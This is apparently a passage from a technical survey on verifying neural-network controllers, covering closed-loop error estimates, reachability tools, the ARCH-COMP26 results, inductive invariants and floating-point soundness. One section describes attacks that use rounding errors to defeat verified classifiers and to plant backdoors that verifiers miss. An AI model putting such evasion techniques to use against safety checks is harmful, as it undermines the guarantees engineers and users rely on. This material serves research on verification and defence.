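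The calculation is useful mainly for comparing designs, and its result is not a failure rate for the real aircraft. With the three wide zones from the assumption study, the same calculation gives 7.7%, partly because a plane can then go from the centre to the edge and off the taxiway in two moves. The calculation also treats errors in position and heading as independent, a simplification the team also made. Păsăreanu and colleagues plan to use finer divisions and to check the models against simulations.

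They made one such comparison by adding a guard that checks TaxiNet's internal activations for patterns that had accompanied large errors on other pictures. The guard rejected 1,983 of the 11,108 pictures, or 17.9%. After a rejection the system takes another picture, and after ten rejections in a row it aborts. On the pictures that passed, the share of correct headings rose from 70% to 76%. This cuts the two-step risk from about 1% to 0.4%, because both of the necessary mistakes become less likely. The error probabilities computed with PRISM were also lower with the guard over longer runs.

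### Searching where a network error would matter

An average error rate can hide a few dangerous situations. Dreossi and colleagues search for those situations directly, with a method they call *compositional falsification*. To avoid searching through all possible pictures, they first simulate their braking system with the always-right classifier described earlier and with one that is always wrong. These simulations need only the car's starting speed and its distance from the obstacle. Each starting condition then falls into one of three groups:

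- The car crashes even if the classifier is always right, so the fault lies elsewhere.
- The car is safe even if the classifier is always wrong, so the search can skip this condition.
- The car is safe with the perfect classifier and crashes with the wrong one. These conditions form the *region of uncertainty*.

The real classifier needs a closer look only in the last group. Dreossi and colleagues generate pictures of a car at the relevant distances and vary its sideways position, its distance and the brightness of the scene. This replaces millions of pixel values with three numbers. They spread the samples evenly over the possible combinations, since purely random samples tend to leave gaps. When the classifier misses a car, they simulate the whole system under those conditions to find out whether a crash follows. If none does, they adjust the region and continue.

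In one demonstration, researchers tested two well-known image classifiers on images of a car on a desert road, using 1,000 combinations of position and brightness. AlexNet tended to miss cars in the middle of the road, which suggests it had seen too few such images in training. Inception-v3 did better overall but missed the car in one image, even though it classified images with similar positions and brightness correctly. A confusion matrix would record that miss as one error in a thousand, without showing the position and brightness at which it occurred.

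The search can miss failures even in principle, because a classifier that is always wrong is not necessarily the worst one. In the Uber crash, the pedestrian's label kept changing, and a planner may cope worse with that than with a constant mistake. If the car is safe with both imaginary classifiers but not with one whose labels keep changing, the starting condition lies outside the region of uncertainty and the search skips it.

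### Changing conditions and correlated errors

The main objection to measured error rates is that they hold only for the conditions in which they were measured. Păsăreanu and colleagues acknowledge that their closed-loop analysis assumes a fixed distribution of pictures and test pictures drawn independently from it. Outdoors, changes in light alone can break the first assumption. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) report in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* that TaxiNet estimated the heading correctly on 91.25% of bright pictures but only 53.87% of dark ones. A test set with equal numbers of each would give an accuracy of 72.56%, which is too low for bright pictures and too high for dark ones.

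Errors in successive frames are also likely to share a cause, but the Markov chain draws each error independently of the last. That is why the two-step example multiplies 0.266 by 0.037, which gives about 1%. If the same glare caused both mistakes, they could occur together in up to 3.7% of runs with exactly the same confusion matrices. This problem is worse for the guard. If each picture independently has a 17.9% chance of rejection, the chance of ten rejections in a row is about 3 in 100 million. In thick fog the guard might reject every picture, and if that happened on even one run in a thousand, the system would abort far more often than the model predicts.

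Confidence intervals address a narrower problem, that the sample may be too small. TaxiNet never classified a left heading as a right one in 2,101 pictures, but at the 95% level that is consistent with a true error rate of up to 0.14%. Păsăreanu and colleagues used a tool called FACT to turn the counts into an interval for the probability of a system failure. FACT was much slower than PRISM and could not get beyond four steps in two hours, even after the team left out errors that never occurred in the data. They could include those errors in only one case, over three steps, and the interval hardly changed. Collecting more pictures narrows the interval, but an interval based only on pictures from sunny days doesn't bound the probability of failure in fog.

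Watson and colleagues deal with changing conditions by measuring a separate confusion matrix for each one. They divide a run into *scenarios*, such as a bright stretch followed by a dark one, and summarize each scenario by the probability of an error from every starting state and the probabilities of ending in each safe state. They can then combine the summaries without analysing the whole run again. If the bright stretch fails with probability 1% and the dark one with probability 10% from any state, the total is

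0.01 + 0.99 × 0.10 = 0.109

or 10.9%. They also give proof rules that bound the risk when nobody knows in advance how many scenarios there will be or in what order. This covers one important kind of correlation, because a dark stretch stays dark for many frames. But an expert has to list the conditions beforehand and supply pictures for each, so snow is not covered unless someone thought of it. Within a scenario, the model still draws each error independently.

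The assumption automaton is a more conservative method. It uses no error rates, so its guarantee holds for any pattern of network errors, including those caused by fog or an attacker. But the plane may stop often, and the model of its movement has to be right. A developer could reasonably use both methods, relying on the automaton to keep the plane safe and using the error rates to estimate how often it will have to stop.

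### The assumptions behind published guarantees

Every guarantee about a model needs assumptions to connect it to a real machine. In *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025) collected 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees from 104 papers, published between 2014 and 2024, on *cyber-physical systems*, which combine software with physical machinery. An assumption could receive several labels, so the shares below are of all 637 labels.

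| Kind of assumption | Share | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Modelling | 53.8% | how the model simplifies the system, how accurate it is, properties of any networks |
| External constraints | 19.0% | surroundings, people, faults, and fixed tools such as simulators |
| Physical | 18.7% | laws of motion, limits of the machinery, starting states, timing |
| Interface and estimation | 8.5% | sensors and perception |

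The taxiing studies make all four kinds of assumption. They assume that a few zones and headings describe the plane well enough, that the light and weather resemble those in the test pictures, that the plane starts on the centre line, and, for the risk estimates, that the confusion matrices are accurate.

Safety was the most common guarantee, accounting for 27% of guarantee labels. Perception assumptions made up a smaller share of the assumptions behind safety than of those behind performance or the existence of a workable control action. This is surprising, since a missed obstacle is primarily a safety problem. Li and colleagues conclude that papers often leave the link between perception and safety unstated. They ask researchers to give limits for sensor noise, delay and missed detections, and to show how the guarantee changes as those limits are relaxed.

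These figures are approximate. Li and colleagues sorted the assumptions by hand, and they warn that their broadest label, system abstraction, may include some that belong under perception. They also think their sample probably contains too few papers about perception. The 8.5% may therefore be too low, although it would have to be several times higher to match modelling.

For guarantees that involve chance, they recommend a standard form that separates two kinds of bad luck:

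Pr over data collections [ Pr over runs [ the guarantee holds ] ≥ 1 − α ] ≥ 1 − δ

If α were 0.01 and δ 0.05 for the taxiing system, the claim would be that the plane stays on the taxiway in at least 99% of runs. A team that repeated the whole study many times with new pictures would be right to make this claim at least 95% of the time. Both figures hold only if operating conditions match those in the data. Li and colleagues treat this match as a separate assumption, which engineers can test by comparing data from operation with the data used in the analysis.

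## What changes when the network's output affects its next input?

A proof about a closed loop has to follow the network and the plant through time. Let Φ be the function that takes a state, runs the network on it and returns the plant's state one control step later. If R₀ is the set of starting states, the *reachable set* after each further step is

Rₖ₊₁ = Φ(Rₖ)

which contains every state that Φ can produce from a state in Rₖ. The system is safe for K steps if none of the sets from R₀ to R_K contains a dangerous state.

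Tools can rarely compute the exact set of states the system can reach at each step. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) describes a common approach, which is to bound one step with the methods for a single pass through a network, then start the next step from the resulting set. This is sound because starting from a set that contains every reachable state gives a set that contains every reachable state at the next step. But the computed set also contains states the system can't reach, and the next step's calculation includes them and introduces more.

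### How the errors accumulate

In a one-variable example, the controller is N(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), the plant moves to x' = x − 0.5 N(x), and x starts in [−1, 1]. N(x) equals x for every x, so x' = 0.5x. The radius of the true set of possible x values (the largest distance from 0) halves at each step and is 1/32, or about 0.03, after five steps.

Suppose a tool that uses plain intervals starts with x in [−r, r]. It bounds each ReLU by [0, r], N by [−r, r] and x' by [−1.5r, 1.5r]. The radius grows by half at each step, reaching 7.6 times its original size after five steps. The intervals allow x = r together with N = −r, which would push x away from 0, but the real controller always pushes x towards 0.

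Linear bounds keep part of the connection between x and N. On [−r, r], each ReLU satisfies αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ (z + r)/2 for any slope α between 0 and 1. Combining the upper line for one unit with the lower line for the other gives

(α + ½)x − r/2 ≤ N(x) ≤ (α + ½)x + r/2

Putting this into the plant's formula places x' within r/4 of (¾ − α/2)x. Since x is at most r in size, the new radius is at most

(¾ − α/2)r + r/4 = (1 − α/2)r

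| Method | Radius multiplied by | Radius after five steps |
|---|---|---|
| true set | 0.5 | 0.03 |
| plain intervals | 1.5 | 7.6 |
| linear bounds, lower slope 0 | 1 | 1 |
| linear bounds, lower slope ½ | 0.75 | 0.24 |
| linear bounds, lower slope 1 | 0.5 | 0.03 |

A slope of 1 is exact here, although it was the worst choice in the earlier single-pass example. The choice of slope matters much more in a loop. With slope ½, the set is 1.5 times as wide as the exact set after one step, 7.6 times as wide after five, and more than 3,300 times as wide after twenty.

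With two or more variables, errors can accumulate even without a network. Suppose the plant rotates its state by 45 degrees at each step, and the tool stores every set as an upright box. If the initial set is a square of half-width 1, the box needs a half-width of √2 after one step, and each further step multiplies that by √2. After eight steps the true set is the original square again, but the box has a half-width of 16.

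### Taylor models and polynomial zonotopes

The main remedy is to keep each variable as a formula in the starting state instead of reducing the set to a box after every step. A zonotope can describe the rotated square exactly. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems using Symbolic Zonotopes and Polynotopes* (Trapiello, Combastel and Zolghadri, 2023) turns each part of the loop into an affine formula over shared symbols, which preserves linear connections between the network and the plant. *NNV* (Tran, Yang and colleagues, 2020) similarly describes the plant's state and the control input with the same set of variables.

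Many plants are nonlinear, so affine formulas fit them poorly. A *Taylor model* replaces a function with a polynomial and an interval that bounds the error. For example,

1/(1 + x²) = 1 − x² + E, where E = x⁴/(1 + x²)

If x lies in [−0.5, 0.5], E lies between 0 and 0.05, so the tool carries forward the polynomial 1 − x² plus the interval [0, 0.05]. Later steps can still use the polynomial's dependence on x, and only the dependence of the small term E on x is lost.

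A *polynomial zonotope* is a zonotope whose formulas may also contain products and powers of the shared symbols. With e between −1 and 1, the pair x = e, y = e² describes a piece of a parabola, which an ordinary zonotope can only enclose in a larger convex shape. *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes* (2022) applies these sets to neural networks because the networks' output sets often have complex shapes that convex sets fit badly. Addition and multiplication are exact in this representation. But Xie and Alanwar (2026) prove in *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* that no polynomial zonotope can match a sigmoid's graph exactly, so a sigmoid always needs an error term.

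Adding terms to a Taylor polynomial reliably reduces its error only within a certain distance of the centre of the set. If x lies in [−2, 2], the error E in the example can reach 3.2, although 1/(1 + x²) never exceeds 1. Adding terms up to x¹⁰ raises the maximum error to 819, while on [−0.5, 0.5] the same terms reduce it to 0.0002. The limit is the distance from the centre to the nearest complex number at which the function becomes infinite. For 1/(1 + x²), that happens where x² = −1, so the limit is 1. For a smooth switch between two controllers, the limit shrinks as the switch becomes sharper, although designers often want sharp switches.

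Xie and Alanwar use Chebyshev polynomials, which approximate a function over the whole interval, instead of Taylor polynomials, which approximate it around one point. For 1/(1 + 25x²) on [−1, 1], a Taylor enclosure of degree 10 is 30 million times as wide as the true range, while the Chebyshev enclosure is 1.3 times as wide. The choice makes no difference if the system contains only polynomials, because neither method then needs to approximate anything.

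Another approach treats all the steps as one problem. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) chains copies of the network and linear bounds on the plant into a single graph, with one copy per step. The tool can then apply branch and bound to the whole graph, splitting a ReLU or the range of a state at any step. This preserves the dependencies between steps, but the graph grows with every step. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) combines forward analysis with backward analysis, which finds the earlier states that lead to a target set.

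### Splitting the starting set

Tools can also divide the starting set and analyse each piece separately. In the example, plain interval arithmetic turns [l, u] into [l − 0.5u, u − 0.5l]. The centre correctly moves halfway to 0, but the width wrongly grows by half. Cutting [−1, 1] into 200 pieces of width 0.01 gives pieces about 0.076 wide after five steps, all within 0.07 of 0, compared with a bound of 7.6 without splitting.

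As with a single pass, splitting takes little compute only when there are few variables. A quadrotor model has 12, so tools split only some of them, and split those unevenly.

### The 2026 ARCH competition

The ARCH competition compares tools on complete closed loops, whereas VNN-COMP tests networks alone. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest edition, in which four tools attempted 12 benchmarks, including cruise control, pendulums, a quadrotor and a spacecraft. The networks are far smaller than the largest in VNN-COMP, with at most five hidden layers and 1,000 neurons. The cruise controller has five layers of 20 units, the quadrotor's network has three hidden layers of 64, and the spacecraft's has two of 256.

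Some benchmarks contain several instances, such as different controllers for the same plant. The table counts the instances that each tool reported.

| Tool | Network | Plant | Verified | Violation found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORA | polynomial zonotopes | polynomial zonotopes | 14 | 7 | 2 |
| CROWN-Reach | linear bounds | Taylor models | 14 | 7 | 1 |
| JuliaReach | zonotopes | Taylor models | 11 | 4 | 2 |
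| immrax | linear bounds | intervals or polytopes | 4 | 2 | 0 |

The tools did not all report the same instances, so the counts are not a ranking, and the organizers do not rank the tools either. One of CORA's proofs covers only a reduced starting set. immrax's result on a benchmark about controlling a rigid body's orientation is listed as a violation in the results table but described as verified in the accompanying text.

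No tool was best on everything. CORA verified the quadrotor in 33 seconds. CROWN-Reach divided its starting set into 1,024 pieces and took 58 minutes, while JuliaReach verified it only for a starting set 100 times narrower in each of six dimensions. On one of the double-pendulum controllers, CORA's result was inconclusive, but CROWN-Reach found a proof in 67 seconds and JuliaReach in about 14 minutes.

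Training can matter more than size in how hard a controller is to verify. In the navigation benchmark, a robot must avoid an obstacle and reach a goal. Its two controllers have the same architecture, with two hidden layers of 64 ReLUs. The designers trained one with standard reinforcement learning and the other for robustness, updating its weights on whole sets of states rather than single points. CORA needed 412 seconds and repeated splitting to verify the standard controller, but only 2.3 seconds to verify the robust one. CROWN-Reach used 640 pieces for the standard controller and 25 for the robust one, and JuliaReach could verify only the robust one.

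Nobody solved the spacecraft docking benchmark, in which the permitted speed rises with distance from the target:

speed ≤ 0.2 + 0.002054 × distance

Sasaki and colleagues blame this nonlinear specification, since both speed and distance are square roots of sums of squares, but other factors probably contributed. CORA's computed set grew out of control over the 40 steps, even though simulated runs looked stable. The starting set is also close to violating the specification, with a speed of 0.396 against a limit of 0.403 at its tightest corner. JuliaReach proved the same specification after halving the range of starting velocities, which lowers the highest starting speed to 0.198.

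CartPole, in which a cart balances a pole, is difficult to verify because its controller acts every 0.02 seconds. The specification covers the period from 8 to 10 seconds, so a proof must cover up to 500 network calls. CORA verified it in 227 seconds, but only after shrinking the starting set to 40% of its width in each of four dimensions, or about 2.6% of its volume. CROWN-Reach's one undecided instance, listed as "Balancing", is probably the same task.

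Progress on these benchmarks has slowed. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) covers five tools on the same 12 benchmarks, and the four tools that returned in 2026 verified essentially the same instances. The main change was speed. JuliaReach's double-pendulum proof took 14 minutes, down from 40.

### Switching between nine networks

The vertical collision-avoidance benchmark adds discrete choices to the loop. Every second, the system gives the pilot one of nine advisories, such as "do not climb" or "climb at least 1,500 feet per minute". It uses nine networks, one for each possible previous advisory. The current network receives the intruder's relative altitude, the aircraft's own climb rate and the time until the two aircraft meet horizontally. It scores all nine advisories, and the system issues the one with the highest score, which also determines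 which network runs next.

The state therefore includes an advisory as well as three numbers. If a tool's bounds allow two advisories to have the highest score, the tool must follow both, each with its own next network. In the worst case, ten steps produce 9¹⁰ sequences, or about 3.5 billion. CROWN-Reach avoids this by proving at each step that only one advisory is possible. CORA and JuliaReach do not support this kind of switching, so their developers wrote special algorithms for it.

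The pilot's choice adds further branches, since most advisories allow three accelerations. The specification covers every choice, but the tools analyzed only two simple pilots, one who always chooses the middle acceleration and one who always chooses whichever brings the aircraft closer to the intruder. The intruder starts 129 to 133 feet below the aircraft, and the two must stay more than 100 feet apart vertically for ten seconds.

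| Starting descent | Middle acceleration | Acceleration towards intruder |
|---|---|---|
| 19.5 ft/s | verified | verified |
| 22.5 ft/s | verified | violation |
| 25.5 ft/s | violation | violation |
| 28.5 ft/s | violation | violation |

CORA and CROWN-Reach gave the same result in all eight cases, and JuliaReach matched them in the four it attempted. Even the proofs in the right-hand column do not cover every pilot, because a pilot who accelerates differently could receive a different advisory later and end up with a smaller separation than the simple rule produces.

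Some of the violations would have occurred whatever the networks advised. The maximum upward acceleration in the benchmark is a third of gravity, or 10.7 ft/s². An aircraft that starts 129 feet above the intruder, descending at 25.5 ft/s, can therefore be at most 108.9 feet above it after one second and 99.5 feet after two, which is a violation.

The two aircraft start 25 seconds from meeting horizontally, and the analysis covers only the first ten seconds. The violation is therefore not yet a near-collision, and a proof over this period doesn't establish that the aircraft pass each other safely.

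### Proofs without a time limit

Extending the analysis step by step cannot cover a system that may run indefinitely. A better method is to find an *inductive invariant*, a set of states that the system can never leave. It must meet three conditions:

- Every starting state is in the set.
- From any state in the set, one control step leads to another state in the set.
- Every state in the set is safe.

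Together these prove that the system is always safe. Errors do not accumulate because the tool needs to analyse only one step. The crosswind proof written in Vehicle used the same reasoning.

In the one-variable example, linear bounds with slope 0 prove that [−1, 1] is an inductive invariant, because they show that x' lies in [−1, 1] whenever x does. These bounds did not narrow the interval over five steps, but they are enough to prove that x never leaves it. Plain intervals also prove this if [−1, 1] is split at 0. When x lies in [0, 1], N lies in [0, 1] and x' lies in [−0.5, 1], and the other half is symmetrical.

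Zhou and Tripakis (2023), in *Compositional Inductive Invariant Based Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, automate this kind of split. A network verifier bounds the outputs for each piece of the invariant, and an SMT solver then checks that every combination of a state and an output leads back into the invariant. If the check fails for a piece, the tool divides that piece. The tool has to keep each output range together with the states that produce it, because a list of all possible outputs would lose that connection, as plain intervals do when they combine x = 1 with N = −1.

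The method was tested on controllers that guide an object through a two-dimensional region, each with two layers of 32 to 1,024 ReLUs. When the Z3 solver was given the whole problem, it took up to 50 minutes for the smaller networks and exceeded a one-hour limit for all those with more than 56 units per layer. The divided method took at most 5.3 seconds. In one of the 18 cases, it showed that the proposed set was not an invariant. The controller may still be safe in that case, because the object may never reach the state from which it would leave the set.

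A person has to propose the invariant, which is hard for systems with many variables. The object in this study has only two. The method also proves only that the object stays in a safe region, not that it ever reaches its goal.

Control engineers use related proofs based on functions of the state. A *barrier function* separates states the system can reach from dangerous ones. A *Lyapunov function* decreases over time until the system reaches its goal, as x² does in the example. Fink, Adiego and colleagues write in *Towards Safe and Robust Neural Network Controllers at CERN* that finding valid functions of this kind for large nonlinear networks remains an active research problem.

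### Staying inside a control envelope

For some systems, such as cruise control and collision avoidance, engineers have already proved which actions are safe. A *control envelope* is a rule that lists the permitted actions in each state without choosing between them. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) introduced VerSAILLE, which reuses these safety proofs for neural networks.

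Suppose a car approaches a slower one with closing speed v and can brake at rate B. It needs a distance of v²/(2B) to match the other car's speed. If the controller acts every T seconds, coasting until the next decision is safe only if the gap is greater than

vT + v²/(2B)

A car that travels at 20 m/s for 1 second before braking at 5 m/s² needs 60 metres to stop. With 70 metres left it may coast, but with 50 metres left it must brake. Within this simplified envelope, a network may choose any permitted action, for instance to save fuel.

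VerSAILLE starts from an envelope that the theorem prover KeYmaera X has shown to be safe for unlimited time, using the plant's differential equations. Another tool turns the envelope into a formula for checking whether an action is permitted in a given state. The soundness theorem is that if the network chooses a permitted action in every state of the envelope's invariant, the system is as safe with the network as with the envelope. The only new task is to check the network's inputs against its outputs, which involves no loop or differential equations.

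Ordinary verifiers cannot do that check directly, because they accept only linear conditions and v² is not linear. Teuber and colleagues therefore developed a second method, Mosaic, which encloses the nonlinear conditions in linear ones and sends those to an existing verifier. If the verifier finds a region of possible violations, Mosaic checks the original conditions there exactly, which it can do because a ReLU network is affine within that region. This makes the method complete as well as sound for polynomial conditions and piecewise-linear networks. In the collision-avoidance study, Mosaic produced about 19,000 queries, while a simpler translation could have produced up to 39 trillion.

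In the first of three case studies, on cruise control, the tool took between 47 and 300 seconds to verify a network or list all its violations. In the second, on a Zeppelin steering in wind, it found that a controller with very good average performance was unsafe in large parts of its state space because it could not handle some rare gusts. The third study covered collision-avoidance networks with six hidden layers of 45 ReLUs, larger than those in the ARCH benchmark. It was limited to intruders in level flight, between 6 and 40 seconds away and up to 8,000 feet above or below.

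Only two of the eight networks examined were proved safe, the ones used after "do not climb" and "do not descend". Each proof took about 20 minutes. The other six had between 5,259 and 49,428 regions of violations. In one violation, the system tells the pilot to climb and then reverses to a descent, which causes a near-collision six seconds later. The two proofs leave out the "clear of conflict" advisory, and a partial search with climbing or descending intruders found violations even for those two networks.

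VerSAILLE requires someone to have already proved a suitable envelope, and such proofs exist for relatively few systems. A network that violates the envelope may still be safe, because the envelope may forbid some harmless actions. The largest networks in the study had 270 ReLUs, far fewer than the 2,048 in Zhou and Tripakis's largest controller, although VerSAILLE's specifications were much more complicated.

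### When the plant model is wrong

All these proofs concern a mathematical model of the plant. Tran and colleagues trained a cruise controller on a linear model of two cars and analysed what happens when the car in front brakes hard. They proved the controller safe on the linear model for three of six ranges of the front car's starting speed. When they added a small friction term to the model, they found violations in all six ranges.

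The added friction term changes a car's acceleration by only about 0.045 m/s² at 30 m/s. An engineer might consider the difference between the two models negligible, but it was enough to invalidate the proofs. Friction may not be the only reason, because the linear model also moved in steps of 0.1 seconds while the other was continuous.

Assumptions about timing can also change the result. In ARCH's single-pendulum benchmark, the controller updates its command every 0.05 seconds and holds it in between. Three tools verified this system. The fourth, immrax, models the network as responding continuously and found a violation under that assumption. Proofs that cover unlimited time also depend on assumptions. VerSAILLE's cruise-control proof, for example, assumes that the car in front keeps a constant speed.

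A proof can cover some uncertainty if the model includes it. In a second version of their experiment, Zhou and Tripakis let the object move between 50% and 100% of the distance the controller commanded at each step. They retrained the networks for these conditions and proved the same invariant for all nine. The guarantee holds for every response in that range, but an engineer still has to show that the real machine stays within it.

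## Does a proof about the network hold for the code that runs?

A proof also depends on a model of the network itself. Most network verifiers treat weights and inputs as real numbers and assume that every sum and product is exact. Deployed networks usually use *floating-point* numbers, which store a fixed number of digits and a power of two, so the computer rounds each result to a number it can store. The common 32-bit format keeps about seven significant decimal digits, and the 64-bit format about sixteen.

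Rounding makes the order of a sum matter. In 32-bit arithmetic, the next number after 2²⁴ (16,777,216) is 2²⁴ + 2, so adding 1 to 2²⁴ gives 2²⁴ again:

(2²⁴ + 1) − 2²⁴ = 0, but (2²⁴ − 2²⁴) + 1 = 1

In 64-bit arithmetic both sums give 1.

ONNX, the file format that most verifiers read, does not specify such details. Cordeiro and colleagues found that its documentation described convolution, a basic operation in image networks, in a single sentence with no formula. Two libraries can therefore load the same file and compute slightly different functions.

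### A function that should never decrease

SoftSign is an activation function defined as x / (1 + |x|). In real arithmetic, it never decreases as x grows. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) shows that it can decrease in 32-bit arithmetic by comparing its value at 15 with its value at 15.00000286102294921875, the third 32-bit number above 15.

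| Step | x = 15 | x ≈ 15.00000286 |
|---|---|---|
| exact value of 1 + x | 16 | 16.00000286 |
| stored value of 1 + x | 16 | 16.00000381 |
| stored result of the division | 0.9375 | 0.93749994 |
| true value of SoftSign | 0.9375 | 0.93750001 |

The numbers a computer can store are twice as far apart just above 16 as just below it, so the computer has to round 1 + x. Here it rounds up, so dividing by the rounded value gives a result that is slightly too small.

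The drop is only about 0.00000006, too small to affect the two-ReLU example, where N never exceeds 1 and the contract allows 1.5. Errors of this size matter only when a property holds by a similarly small margin.

### Inputs at the edge of a proof

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, deliberately looked for inputs with such small margins. They trained one small classifier on MNIST and another on CIFAR-10. They then used MIPVerify, a complete verifier based on a mixed-integer solver, to prove that small changes to a picture would not alter its label. Their attack had three steps:

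1. Darken the picture until MIPVerify can only just prove the property, so that darkening it by another ten-millionth makes the proof fail.
2. Use MIPVerify to find the permitted change that brings the picture closest to a different label.
3. Run the real code on the changed picture, adjust its pixels at random by up to 0.0000002, and keep the adjustments that bring the scores closer to a mistake.

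They tried this on 32 pictures from each data set with five implementations of convolution. In 82 of the 320 cases, they found a misclassified picture that MIPVerify's proof had ruled out.

| Implementation | MNIST, out of 32 | CIFAR-10, out of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| processor, matrix multiplication | 2 | 16 |
| processor, default method | 3 | 12 |
| graphics card, matrix multiplication | 1 | 7 |
| graphics card, implicit matrix multiplication | 3 | 6 |
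| graphics card, Winograd | 7 | 25 |

The Winograd algorithm is faster than the others but has larger rounding errors, which probably explains why it failed most often. The attack moves every picture to the edge of what MIPVerify can prove, so these figures are not failure rates for ordinary pictures.

CROWN, which uses linear bounds, was less vulnerable. It verified 29 of the 32 original MNIST pictures but none of the darkened ones, because its bounds are too loose to prove properties with such tiny margins.

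This looseness does not protect against an attacker who designs the network. Jia and Rinard built a small network in which one unit narrowly stays off for every permitted input in exact arithmetic. CROWN proved that the label could not change, but rounding switched the unit on in all five implementations and changed the label. An attacker could also multiply the outputs by ten million to make the scores look normal.

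### Networks that react to the computer

Some verifiers allow for rounding in their own calculations by rounding every lower limit down and every upper limit up, so their intervals always contain the exact answer. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) calls this *theoretical soundness*. A verifier has *practical soundness* if its intervals contain every answer that the deployed code could produce.

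In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, the sum of 512 ones, 2²⁴ and −2²⁴ depends on the order of addition. Adding them in that order gives 512, the exact answer. If the code starts with 2²⁴ and then adds the ones, each 1 is lost to rounding and the result is 0. An interval calculation that uses the first order gives [512, 512], which excludes the 0. One that starts with 2²⁴ gives [0, 1024], which includes both results.

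Szász and colleagues prove that intervals contain the computed answer if the verifier uses the same precision, rounding and order as the code. If the order can vary, intervals miss a possible answer for some sums, and so do linear bounds and zonotopes. Adding the numbers in order of size does not always give the most extreme answer, and the team suspects that finding the order that does is NP-hard.

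They used sums like this to build *backdoors*, hidden switches that change a network's behaviour, into an MNIST classifier. The classifier normally labels 98.11% of test pictures correctly, but only 0.11% when the backdoor is active. Two backdoors respond to the precision of the arithmetic, and three to the order of addition. They ran the order-based ones in eight settings, combining two software libraries, a processor or a graphics card, and one or ten pictures at a time. They also tested ten configurations of eight verifiers.

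| Backdoor | Settings that activated it | Verifier configurations that missed it |
|---|---|---|
| precision | the precision it was built for | 10 of 10 |
| order, easy to detect | 5 of 8 | 0 of 10 |
| order, harder | 1 of 8 | 6 of 10 |
| order, hardest (512 ones) | 0 of 8 | 10 of 10 |

With the PyTorch library on a graphics card, the easiest backdoor was active when the network processed one picture at a time but not when it processed ten at once. An engineer might change that setting for speed without expecting it to affect a safety proof.

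The middle order-based backdoor is stronger evidence than the hardest one, because no tested setting activated the hardest. An attacker needs control over the weights, so these attacks matter most to a company that accepts an outside network because it passed verification. Neither study measures how often rounding accidentally invalidates a proof. This is probably rare when the property holds by a wide margin.

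### Verifying the C code

Another option is to verify the program that runs. *Software verifiers* analyse code in languages such as C, and many model floating-point arithmetic at the level of individual bits. Manino and colleagues tested eight verifiers on NeuroCodeBench 2.0, which has 912 C programs ranging from single functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. Each program contains an assertion, which can fail in 462 of the programs.

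The team needed to know the right answers in advance. For functions of one input, they could try every possible 32-bit number. Of 115 basic properties of mathematical and activation functions, such as cos(x) ≤ 1, 29 failed in 32-bit arithmetic. They designed other programs to have known answers, for example by encoding logic puzzles with known solutions as networks. For the last two categories, which come from VNN-COMP, the team reran known counterexamples on the C code and dropped two properties whose counterexamples no longer worked. The 125 "safe" answers in these categories still come from verifiers that assume real arithmetic, so some could be wrong.

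The table gives the average share of programs that the eight tools answered correctly and incorrectly.

| Category | Programs | Source of the right answer | Correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| single network layers | 86 | construction | 42% | 4% |
| activation functions | 57 | trying every input | 25% | 16% |
| mathematical functions | 58 | trying every input | 16% | 14% |
| networks with a limited slope | 108 | construction | 9.8% | 0% |
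| logic puzzles as networks | 96 | construction | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| approximations of a polynomial | 96 | trying every input | 6.6% | 0% |
| Hopfield networks, which correct errors in a pattern | 80 | construction | 5.9% | 3.8% |
| reinforcement-learning controllers | 296 | VNN-COMP | 3% | 0% |
| probability density estimators | 35 | VNN-COMP | 0% | 0% |

The average tool gave correct answers for 11% of the programs and incorrect ones for 3%. Each run could use up to 15 minutes of processor time and 15 GB of memory. Individual results varied widely.

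| Tool | Correct | False proofs of safety | False alarms | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 371 | 0 | 121 | 420 |
| ESBMC | 162 | 0 | 0 | 750 |
| Pinaka | 115 | 0 | 82 | 715 |
| PeSCo | 49 | 10 | 0 | 853 |
| CPAchecker | 37 | 0 | 0 | 875 |
| UAutomizer | 36 | 0 | 12 | 864 |
| 2LS | 14 | 0 | 0 | 898 |
| DIVINE | 9 | 0 | 0 | 903 |

PeSCo's ten errors are the most serious, because each time it reported an unsafe program as safe. ESBMC has the best record among the tools that made no errors. The study's researchers all help develop ESBMC, but they ran the public 2024 version unchanged.

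ESBMC does not scale well beyond very small networks. It solved 16 of the 108 programs with slope-limited networks, and ten of these have hidden layers of only four units and fewer than 80 parameters. For every larger network it solved, it only had to find a counterexample.

Many false alarms came from calls to C's standard mathematical library. CBMC often treated the result of such a call as an almost arbitrary number, much like the havocked network calls described earlier. 180 of the programs use these functions, so Manino and colleagues gave the tools C source code for them. With code from the MUSL library, CBMC's errors over the whole benchmark fell from 121 to 25 and Pinaka's from 82 to 5. But the extra code gave the tools more to analyse. PeSCo's errors rose from 10 to 45 and CPAchecker's from 0 to 17, while 2LS, DIVINE and UAutomizer stopped giving answers. The overall share of correct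 answers fell slightly, from 10.9% to 9.8%.

The team also ran older and newer versions of ESBMC on the same programs.

| Version | Correct | False proofs of safety | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 110 | 10 | 73 |
| 2021 | 211 | 34 | 81 |
| 2022 | 421 | 234 | 81 |
| 2023 | 436 | 210 | 85 |
| 2024 | 162 | 0 | 0 |
| 2025 | 231 | 10 | 0 |
| 2026 | 114 | 0 | 0 |

The 2022 and 2023 versions had a bug in *k-induction*, a method for proving properties of loops, which made them report far too many programs as safe. Nobody noticed the bug until the first version of the benchmark appeared. Counting only correct answers would make the 2023 version look the best.

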